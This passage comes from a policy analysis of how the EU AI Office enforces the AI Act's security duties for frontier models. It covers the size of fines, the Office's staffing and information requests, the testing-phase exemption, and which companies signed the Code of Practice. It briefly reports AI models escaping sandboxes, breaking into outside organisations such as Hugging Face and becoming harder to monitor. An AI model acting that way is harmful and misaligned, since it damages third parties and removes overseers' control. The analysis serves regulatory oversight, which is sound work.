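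Suppose this larger company could bring its security up to the legal standard for €200 million. If it thought only about the fine, it would compare that cost with the maximum fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The upgrade is worthwhile if

chance × €600 million > €200 million,

so the chance must be greater than one in three. That is a high figure for a weakness that outsiders cannot see.

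The calculation also overstates the fine's deterrent effect, because it assumes that the upgrade would remove the risk completely. If the upgrade only cut the chance of a fine from 50% to 20%, the company would save an expected €180 million and still be €20 million worse off. The Commission must also keep a fine proportionate, so it will seldom impose the maximum. If it usually imposed a quarter of the maximum, €150 million, the upgrade would not pay for itself even if the fine were certain. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a higher ceiling of 6% of turnover. Christoph points out that none of the Commission's early cases under it led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, in December 2025, was €120 million, against the social network X.

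The financial case for the same upgrade is different for other companies. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the 3% applies to the whole group's turnover. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion, so a chance of about one in 45 of being fined that much would be enough to justify spending €200 million. A start-up with a frontier model and a turnover of €1 billion would face at most €30 million. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore face very different fines, even though the theft of either model could do similar damage.

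Losing access to the market would cost much more. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU, and a year-long withdrawal would cost it €2 billion in profit. A one-in-ten chance of that would justify the upgrade even without a fine. If the company also expected the maximum fine, a chance of about one in 13 would be enough. The loss would be smaller if it could offer European customers an older model in the meantime, and larger if they moved to a competitor and stayed there.

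The company also has its own reasons to invest in security, since a theft could give a rival its most valuable asset. The fine only has to provide the rest of the incentive.

### What is missing from the pyramid?

The Office's powers fit the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite fairly well at the bottom and the top. Technical compliance dialogues form the base. A request for information works much like a warning letter, because it shows the company that the Office is paying attention and that a false answer will be expensive. Evaluations, commitments and fines come next, and withdrawal from the market is at the top. The Act has no criminal penalties for model providers and no licence to revoke, since a company does not need permission to launch a model.

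The Office has fewer options between its mildest and harshest measures. It has no quick order for a minor security lapse and no penalty that grows while a company delays. Daily penalties of the kind it can impose for AI systems would make a large difference. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million a day, so after 73 days of delay it would have paid €200 million, as much as the upgrade costs. Under Article 101, the Commission instead has to build a case for a fine, and then another if the company still does nothing.

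Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will find it politically impossible to use that sanction except in extreme cases, and companies know this. The Commission is better placed because it can also impose fines. But withdrawing a popular model would cut off European businesses that had broken no rule, and it is hard to imagine the Commission doing that over a lapse such as an unencrypted disk. It might well do so after a serious theft, or if a company refused to let evaluators in.

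Restricting a model's access to the market puts the least pressure on a provider before launch. The Code's security commitments apply during development, when the provider may have only an internal version that brings in no revenue in Europe. The Commission could keep that model off the market, but this would cost the company little until the launch date and would not make the weights any harder to steal.

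### Is the real limit the number of staff?

Christoph argues that the Office has too few people for its mandate. Agence Europe reported that the Office had more than 140 staff in the months before its enforcement powers began, including about 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen told the Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The 38 extra staff announced in July would bring the total to about 180 if all of them joined the Office.

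Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, although the comparison is rough because other units also supervise models. Christoph thinks the pool of outside evaluators who can assess frontier models is smaller still. The 2026 amendment added a large class of AI systems to the Office's work. It lets the Office recover enforcement costs from operators of those systems who break the rules, but not from model providers.

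Staff numbers limit some powers much more than others. A few officials can request and read a company's latest red-team report. Evaluating how well the company protects its weights would need specialists in cloud systems, hardware and insider threats, probably for months, and the Office could run only a few such evaluations at once. Hiring would help, but under Article 93 the Office would still need an evaluation before it could order a security measure such as disk encryption.

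## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

By early December 2026 the AI Office was publicly known to have used only one of its formal powers, the request for information. It sent a first round of requests to more than 30 companies in August and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It had not fined any provider.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed them on their incidents |
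| 24 August | The Office sends its first requests for information |
| 9 October | Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients |
| 6 November | The Office sends both companies specific questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies, according to one report |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings, in December or January |

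### The requests of August

Published accounts date the AI Office's first requests for information to either 24 or 29 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, which is the more reliable date because his firm represents model providers in the EU. The first requests cannot date from 29 August, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman on 26 August about requests that had already gone out.

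It is less clear how many companies had to answer questions about security. The spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models, which suggests they all got the same questions. Nemko Digital, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. One went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright, including the summary of training content that the Act requires them to publish.

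Mätzler's account probably explains the difference. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, beyond those sent to general-purpose providers. The figure of 30 therefore seems to count every recipient, and only some of them had to explain how they protect their models. The Commission has not published how many did.

The AI Office has not published its questions to developers. According to Nemko Digital, it asked whether they have appropriate cybersecurity and physical safeguards for their models, and sought evidence of measures to prevent theft "by either people or other AI systems". These questions cover both parts of the legal duty, which applies to the model and its physical infrastructure. The reported wording fits a model stealing another company's weights better than a model copying its own. Only the Office and the companies can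 tell whether the questions mentioned self-exfiltration, encryption or the Security Goal.

According to Nemko Digital, the remaining security-related questions were about the access developers give outside evaluators, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after launch. Signatories should already have given the Office much of this in their Model Reports. The Office may have asked anyway because some recipients had not signed the Code, or because the reports were too general, which the Code's loose rules on describing security allow.

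According to Mätzler, the Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". The title was unfortunate, because a company is allowed to ignore a "simple request" about an AI system. Questions about Article 55 can only concern models, so the Office was almost certainly relying on Article 91, which requires a provider to answer. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests to several Chinese firms as binding. A provider that took the title literally and did not reply would risk a fine.

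### What did the Office ask OpenAI and Anthropic, and when?

At the end of July, the Commission was still relying on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell it. A Commission official quoted in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* said that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

The Commission at first declined to name the companies that had received requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, but none had responded when it published its report. On 9 October, dpa reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic. She had said in August that close dialogue was the reason some developers did not get a formal request, but these two got one despite their talks with the Commission.

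On the same day, Virkkunen addressed the scientific panel of independent experts. Constantin reports that she listed security among the topics of the first requests, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question matches the sandboxing measure in Appendix 4.4 of the Code much more closely than the question about theft does. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better versions of themselves. Two of the chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and Bengio, sit on the panel, so the Office can ask them what they meant by it.

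Reports differ on whether the Office had by then asked about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, adds that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations.

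Virkkunen gave a different account to journalists in Lisbon in November. ECO quotes her as saying that the Office had first asked the largest companies what protections they had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored those models once on the market. The companies had answered, and the Office was analysing the replies. It did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until Friday 6 November.

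Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the breaches to October, but its description closely matches the November questions. In both accounts, the Commission wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Virkkunen's version deserves the most weight, since she was speaking on the record about her own department's letters. Bloomberg's sources may have got the date wrong by a few weeks, or may have meant an informal approach before the letters. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company, which fits a general one before 9 October and a specific one on 6 November.

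In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, and which models were responsible. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about changed practices is the most useful one for security. A list of what a company changed after a breach shows which defences it found inadequate, which a flattering description of those defences could hide. A good answer would also help the Office judge other companies' sandboxes.

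KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November, 18 days after the questions went out. No report mentions similar follow-up questions to other developers, although Borak lists Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose models had been involved in hacking incidents.

### The planned proceedings

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could then open investigations. About a month later, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers, but did not confirm or deny the plan.

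Opening proceedings would not amount to finding a breach, and the case would not necessarily examine how the companies protect their model weights. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that basis, the Commission would rely mainly on the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, and less on the duty to provide adequate cybersecurity. It would examine the sandboxes either way, but it could win such a case without establishing whether either company encrypts its weights.

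Uuk reports that the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. This concern applies especially to security, where the Code calls for descriptions and very little proof from signatories.

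American pressure makes it harder for the Commission to open cases. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions his irritation at recent antitrust fines. An EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers on American companies because Europe depends on their technology. According to the same report, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders.

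### Does the Act apply to a model still under test?

The companies have a serious legal objection to any case about the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before launch. If these provisions mean what they appear to mean, the Act does not cover a model that has not yet been released, or anything the model does during a test.

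Technology companies were disputing that the Act applies to unreleased models well before the Commission sent any requests. Euronews (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power, evaluate their models. Some of the companies' critics read the law the same way. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Their reading helps the companies, though they have a reason to stress the gap because they want the EU to revive its plans for AI liability rules.

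The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. He gave cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse as examples.

The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, so at least one duty applies before launch. If the exemption covered everything that happens before launch, these provisions would have little effect.

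The companies could answer the point about development by saying that the duty begins at launch, by which time a provider must have dealt with any risk that arose while it was building the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, takes a similar view in the AFP report. He says developers must have dealt with safety risks before they put a model on sale, and points out that the companies were still running tests when the recent incidents occurred. This reading gives the word "development" a purpose without cancelling the exemption.

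Regnier's condition, that the loss of control must affect the internal market, is harder to find in the text. It resembles the definition of systemic risk, but Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go wrong. The article does contain an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape onto the internet hardly fits that definition, even though it happens in the real world, because the developer was trying to prevent it.

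A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption covers testing but not an attack on an outside company. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly, and lawmakers wanted this one to leave room for research, which does not require immunity for damage to others. The argument is reasonably strong when a model breaks into someone else's systems, but much weaker for a lapse that stays inside the company, such as an unencrypted training snapshot.

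The Commission may not need to win the argument about the internal model. Article 2(8) protects testing only before a model is placed on the market, and Anthropic's disclosure also covered two named models. If one of them was on the European market when it broke into another organisation, the Commission could build its case on that incident. Anthropic could reply that it was testing a new version that had not yet launched, and the case would then depend on when a new version counts as a new model.

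### What follows for weights before launch?

The dispute is limited to models that a company is still training or testing, and models that it uses only internally. The Code also counts a commercial chatbot's weights as "unreleased", but that model is on the market, so the duty in Article 55 plainly applies to it.

Suppose a provider leaves a model's weights unprotected and launches the model in the EU on 1 June. If a thief exploits this to copy the weights on 2 June, the provider has a problem under Article 55 on any reading. If the thief copies them on 30 May, the companies' reading suggests that the provider broke no security duty, although the theft is just as dangerous.

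Regnier's test would not clearly cover the earlier theft either. He spoke of a loss of control that affects the internal market, and the theft of a model may not affect anything for months. If the stolen model is later used to attack a European hospital, it is too late to protect it. A security duty has to apply before the harm, so a test that depends on harm suits an escaped agent much better than a theft.

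The Code fills the gap for signatories. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as requiring providers to protect their models "along the entire lifecycle", which includes training. The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate with that promise in it, which suggests they thought the Act went at least as far. But a code of practice only helps companies comply with the Act and cannot extend it. If a court accepted the companies' reading, signatories would still have promised to protect a model in training, but the Office could not fine them for breaking that promise. During training, the Code would then be closer to self-regulation than to co-regulation.

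In practice the gap is narrower than the legal argument suggests. The Office can ask about the infrastructure that holds models already on the market, and improving it will usually also protect the new models stored there. If someone steals a snapshot of a model shortly before launch, the provider must also deal with the consequences when it launches, because the snapshot is very close to the finished model.

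The rules are weakest for models that a company never launches. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own staff because it is too dangerous or too valuable to sell. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It also excludes models in research and development. A company would struggle to call it research if it used an unlaunched model every day to write ordinary business software, but would have a much better case if it used the model to design the next one. The weights of a model used that way are among those a foreign intelligence service would most want.

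If the Commission opens proceedings, it could settle part of this without waiting for a court. It could accept binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to protect the weights of their most capable models from the start of training, whether or not they launch them. The companies would not have to concede that the Act requires this protection.

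## Who signed, who refused, and what do their choices reveal?

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code, but xAI accepted only one chapter and Meta refused to sign. A refusal could mean that the security commitments are too demanding, or it could have nothing to do with security. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, and the AI Office sent them formal questions a year later, so signing evidently does not prevent regulatory scrutiny.

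### The list of signatories

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories and updates it as it confirms new signatures. In September 2026, the list included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The table shows where the best-known developers stood.

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and Security |
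|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Many of the 21, including the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the business software firm ServiceNow, have little to do with frontier models. The Safety and Security chapter matters only for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company without such a model may sign the chapter too, but should then specify which of its models the measures will cover. In practice, Commitment 6 probably affects the seven developers in the table that signed the chapter and few others.

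Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about security and about 20 received questions about copyright. The first figure gives a rough idea of how many companies the AI Office considers relevant to security. The two figures together roughly match the 30 or so recipients that a spokesman mentioned in August. If all seven signatories were among the ten, about three places would be left for Meta and the Chinese developers, but the Commission has not published the names.

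The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of them had gone, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on the list. The companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have removed them because they turned out not to provide a general-purpose model. Every large developer that had signed by April was still listed in September.

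xAI has changed hands since it signed. It is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, although the Commission still listed it under its old name in September 2026. A new owner does not by itself end a promise that the company made, and the Act applies to whichever company places Grok on the European market. The merger could make a breach more expensive, because the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole group.

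Chinese developers have said the least. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major companies that have not signed, and none was on the Commission's list in September. None of the three appears to have explained why in public. The AI Office evidently thinks the Act applies to Chinese firms, since dpa reported that several had to answer its requests. Virkkunen did not say whether the requests to them concerned security, copyright or both.

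The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed. That description fits the American and European developers but not the Chinese ones.

### What did Meta and xAI object to?

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by Euronews that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

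Kaplan also pointed to a letter that more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses had signed earlier that month, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'*. He wrote that Meta shared the businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to a Reuters passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He does not mention security or name a chapter or measure in any of these passages.

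The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis, since the drafters left terms such as "inferior" and "unreleased" undefined. But refusing to sign increases uncertainty about security, because the provider then has to work out alone what "adequate" means.

Signing carries one legal risk that refusing avoids. A signature is a public promise, and customers or shareholders might sue a company that breaks it. A cautious lawyer could therefore prefer a vague duty to a precise promise.

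The complaint about scope is harder to apply to security, because Article 55 explicitly requires providers to protect their models and infrastructure. The drafters arguably went further than the Act by setting a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights and by requiring protection for models still in training. Kaplan may or may not have had these points in mind.

xAI was more specific. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter because it "supports AI safety". The other parts of the Act and the Code, it added, contained requirements that were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach". The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), which carried the statement, notes that the company did not immediately reply when asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. More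 than a year later it still had not.

The copyright terms are fairly demanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, signatories respect machine-readable signals such as robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may copy from a website. They keep their crawlers away from sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They also build technical safeguards against infringing output and handle complaints from rights holders. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories document each model, keep the documents for ten years and answer requests from downstream providers within 14 days.

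xAI therefore accepted the part of the Code that contains the Security Goal, the 25 objectives in Appendix 4 and the five-day deadline, and rejected the parts on paperwork and training data. Its case says very little against the security commitments. If anything, it suggests that a company that disliked most of the Code found them tolerable. It may even have found them useful, since "adequate" security is harder to interpret alone than a duty to have a copyright policy. Whether xAI carries them out well is a separate matter.

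Google signed the code, although its public criticism of the rules resembled that of Meta, which did not sign. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google announced its signature with a warning that the Act could have unintended consequences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

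### What does a signature earn?

The main benefit of signing is an easier review by the regulator. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A signatory can still fail that review, but it knows in advance what the Commission will check.

The Commission also gave signatories leeway for unfinished work in the first year. It cited the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example of work that might take time, which suggests it did not expect even willing companies to have all of them in place in August 2025.

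This patience mattered little while the Commission could not impose fines. It might matter more if the AI Office examines what companies did during that year. Unlike Meta, which did not sign, a signatory with unencrypted backups in autumn 2025 could then cite the Commission's promise.

When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, Article 101 specifies no discount, and it leaves open whether a company that signed and then ignored its promises should pay less than one that never signed. A company could not calculate the reduction before deciding whether to sign.

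A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. If the Commission updates the text, the AI Office will invite each signatory to sign the new version, so a company that disliked a stricter Commitment 6 could decline. But because the list of signatories is public, a large developer would find it hard to leave quietly, and it would still be bound by the Act.

The first months of enforcement suggest that signing brings less relief than the Commission advertised. Signing could not reasonably have protected OpenAI and Anthropic from questions about their incidents, but both had also received the earlier, general request.

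Taking part in the informal talks with the AI Office may matter as much as signing, because the requests about copyright went to companies that had stayed out of the talks. A company could presumably join the talks without signing, which further reduces the advantage of signing for a developer with good relations with the AI Office.

### What does a refuser have to show?

A provider that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences.

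A security gap analysis could go through Appendix 4 one objective at a time. The table shows three entries a hypothetical refuser might write.

| What the Code lists | What the refuser does | What it has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with keys on a security chip in the computer | Encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in a separate, tamper-resistant device | Why the keys are just as safe there |
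| A review of access permissions at least every six months | Reviews them once a year | How it notices when somebody keeps access they no longer need |
| Background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights | Checks employees only | What stops a malicious contractor |

The first entry would cause little trouble, because a signatory could make the same substitution. The second is weaker, but a refuser might make up for this with software that cancels unused permissions automatically. The third leaves the company with no answer to what the Code calls an insider threat, and the AI Office could reasonably doubt that its security is adequate.

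The exercise shows that the Code influences even companies that reject it, since a refuser that follows the Commission's suggestion writes a document organised around the text it declined to sign. Mätzler similarly says the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Office's requests for information to companies came with guidelines on how outside evaluations should work. The Office can therefore tell non-signatories what it expects without asking them to sign.

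However, the Commission gives a gap analysis only as an example, so the company could choose another standard. It could argue that it meets RAND's SL3, which is stricter than Appendix 4 on some points. It could also set its own timetable for updating its documents and avoid a formal Security Goal. But it would have to persuade the AI Office that its chosen standard provides "adequate" protection, and it would have no assessed text to rely on if the Office disagreed.

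The Commission also says that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models. It explains that it will understand less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model throughout its lifecycle. This reason is sensible, but the prospect of more requests also puts some pressure on companies to sign.

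The same rule applies chapter by chapter, so xAI can rely on the Code for its security duty but has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta has to do this for all three. Outsiders cannot judge how well it has done so, because the AI Office must keep anything Meta has sent confidential.

### Why would a company refuse?

There is little sign that the security commitments deterred Meta from signing. The Act requires Meta to secure its models whether or not it signs, and seven competitors accepted the same commitments, including the much smaller Mistral. If Meta had objected only to security, it could have signed the Transparency and Copyright chapters and left out Safety and Security. The Commission set no deadline for signing, so Meta has had plenty of time to do this.

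The security commitments could still be one reason among several for refusing to sign. The Safety and Security chapter also covers risk assessment, outside evaluators and incident reports, and the Commission lets companies sign by chapter but not by commitment, so no company can sign everything except Commitment 6. If Meta disliked the chapter, its refusal would look the same whether it objected to encrypting weights or to letting outsiders test its models.

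xAI said the copyright terms were part of the reason for its choice. There is less evidence that they influenced Meta. Authors had sued Meta in the United States over the books it used for training, so its lawyers had reason to read the copyright chapter carefully. But authors had also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, and both signed. If copyright had been Meta's only obstacle, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later.

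Meta may also have refused because its business depended on publishing weights. At the time, its leading models were the Llama family, which anyone could download. The security commitments end once a model's weights are public, so they would have been less of a burden for Meta than for a company that keeps its weights private.

Suppose two developers train equally good models, and both models overtake the best downloadable one on 1 March. One developer publishes its model's weights on 1 June, so Commitment 6 requires it to protect them from theft for three months. The other launches on the same day but keeps its weights private. If open models need another four months to overtake this model, the commitment covers it until about 1 October, or seven months in all. For simplicity, this example assumes that the published model is not quite good enough to end the other's coverage.

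Publishing weights is therefore a poor reason to object to the security commitments, but it could be a reason to object to other parts of the Code. Signatories build safeguards against copyright infringement into their models, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove those safeguards. Signatories also monitor how people use their models after launch, which is much harder when the models run on other people's computers. Not every rule is harder for an open developer, though, since signatories give independent evaluators access to their models, and publishing a model is one way to do that.

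Mistral's signature weakens this explanation, since Mistral is well known for publishing weights and accepted all three chapters. Meta has also moved away from publishing all its weights. In September 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it introduced Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude. Later that month it published the weights of Muse Spark Open but wanted to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

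Before Meta announced that decision, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that whether Meta published Muse Wonder's weights would determine how it files in Europe. The effect on paperwork is probably small because, as she had pointed out in September, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. The choice matters more for security, because Meta now has to protect the weights of its strongest model for as long as they stay valuable, just as OpenAI does. If Meta refused to sign in 2025 because it published its weights, that reason no longer applies to the model thieves would most want to steal.

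Meta may also have expected few consequences for refusing. In July 2025 the AI Office could not impose fines for another year, and Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That expectation would explain why Meta rejected all three chapters when it could have signed only some. But Google and Microsoft signed, even though they faced the same regulator and had the same government's support.

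Meta does not reject every code under the Act. In July 2026 it signed a separate one on labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) connects the decision with a labelling policy Meta announced in February 2024. The European Commission lists Meta as a signatory of that code, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not xAI, Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek. Meta signed days before the labelling duty took effect, so it does not seem to assume that the EU will never enforce its rules. But signing also required little of Meta, because it was already labelling such content.

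A simple calculation shows why a refusal alone cannot settle the question. A company that looks only at costs signs if

extra cost of the Code's promises < cost of proving compliance another way + chance of extra scrutiny × cost of that scrutiny.

Suppose a company that refuses to sign must spend €5 million to prove compliance another way, and another €50 million if it faces extra scrutiny. If keeping the Code's promises would cost it an extra €30 million, it signs only if it puts the chance of that scrutiny above 50%. If the promises would cost only €10 million extra, the threshold is 10%. A company facing the higher cost refuses if it expects a 40% chance, and one facing the lower cost refuses if it expects a 5% chance. The first finds the Code expensive and the second is betting on weak enforcement, but outsiders can't tell which reason lies behind a refusal.

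Objections to the Code's treatment of security, copyright or open models would make signing less appealing to Meta, while an expectation of weak enforcement would make refusing less risky. Meta's public statements do not show how burdensome it considered the commitments or how much risk it saw in refusing. The best reading is that Meta objected broadly to the Code and found it easier to refuse because it expected few consequences. The evidence cannot show how much each reason contributed, or whether Meta would have signed a version without the copyright chapter.

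There is even less evidence of the Chinese developers' reasons. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, which would shorten how long Commitment 6 applied to them. They may also expect the AI Office to struggle to enforce a fine against a company with few assets in Europe, or they may not want to give a foreign regulator an unredacted Framework. These are guesses, and there is no public statement to test them against.

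Outsiders could learn more from Meta's next decision than from its first. Because Muse Wonder is proprietary, Meta has much the same security problem as the companies that signed, and it could adopt the safety chapter alone at any time. If it did, its remaining objections would clearly be to the other two chapters. If it still refused, the AI Office could learn the most by comparing Meta's own security measures with Appendix 4. A close match would mean that Meta objected to making the commitment but accepted the security work involved.

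## Have the commitments changed how companies secure their models?

Only the AI Office can read a signatory's full Framework and Model Reports, so everyone else has to rely on what companies publish. The published documents show that most large developers had promised to protect their model weights before the Code existed, and that signatories still differ widely in how much they promise. The Code has changed how OpenAI describes and organises its security. It is much less clear whether the Code has made any company's weights harder to steal.

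### What had companies promised before the Code?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, almost two years before the final Code. In these policies, developers explain which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

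METR (2025) examined twelve of these policies in March 2025, checking for weight security among other elements. In its December update, METR still counted twelve, and all of them covered weight security except the one from Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR's list did not grow during the first five months of the Code, and it did not include Mistral, which had signed the Code.

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, compared each measure in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not treat these passages as evidence of legal compliance, since a sentence in a policy shows only that a company has made a related promise. The March draft they used also still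 presented the security measures as examples. But their result suggests that the drafters mostly wrote down ideas that leading companies had already accepted.

Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, which it had made on its own initiative, are kept on a page that logs changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to require approval from more than one person for access to model weights, to make that access temporary, and to let employee computers run only approved software. It also planned to plant fake model weights to expose intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. Appendix 4 of the Code requires neither decoys nor approval by more than one person. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but wrote that many of the measures were already in place.

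In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The standard included measures to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers, the same broad group that the Code's minimum covered two months later.

OpenAI (2025) reported in February that it had invested in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for its unreleased weights. When it signed the Code, it wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces" many of its safety and transparency measures, and it did not claim to be starting anything new.

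### What do companies now promise in public?

The table below draws on the policies that METR and the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025, and on newer documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company counts as stating a Security Goal if it tells the public which attackers its security should withstand, whatever it calls the statement. "None recorded" means that neither comparison includes such a statement.

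| Company | Signed the chapter? | Public Security Goal? | Attackers named | RAND level | Outside review of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, in substance | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state programmes (2025 policy) | SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Independent audits and testing planned |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | None | None | SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification, outside assessments |
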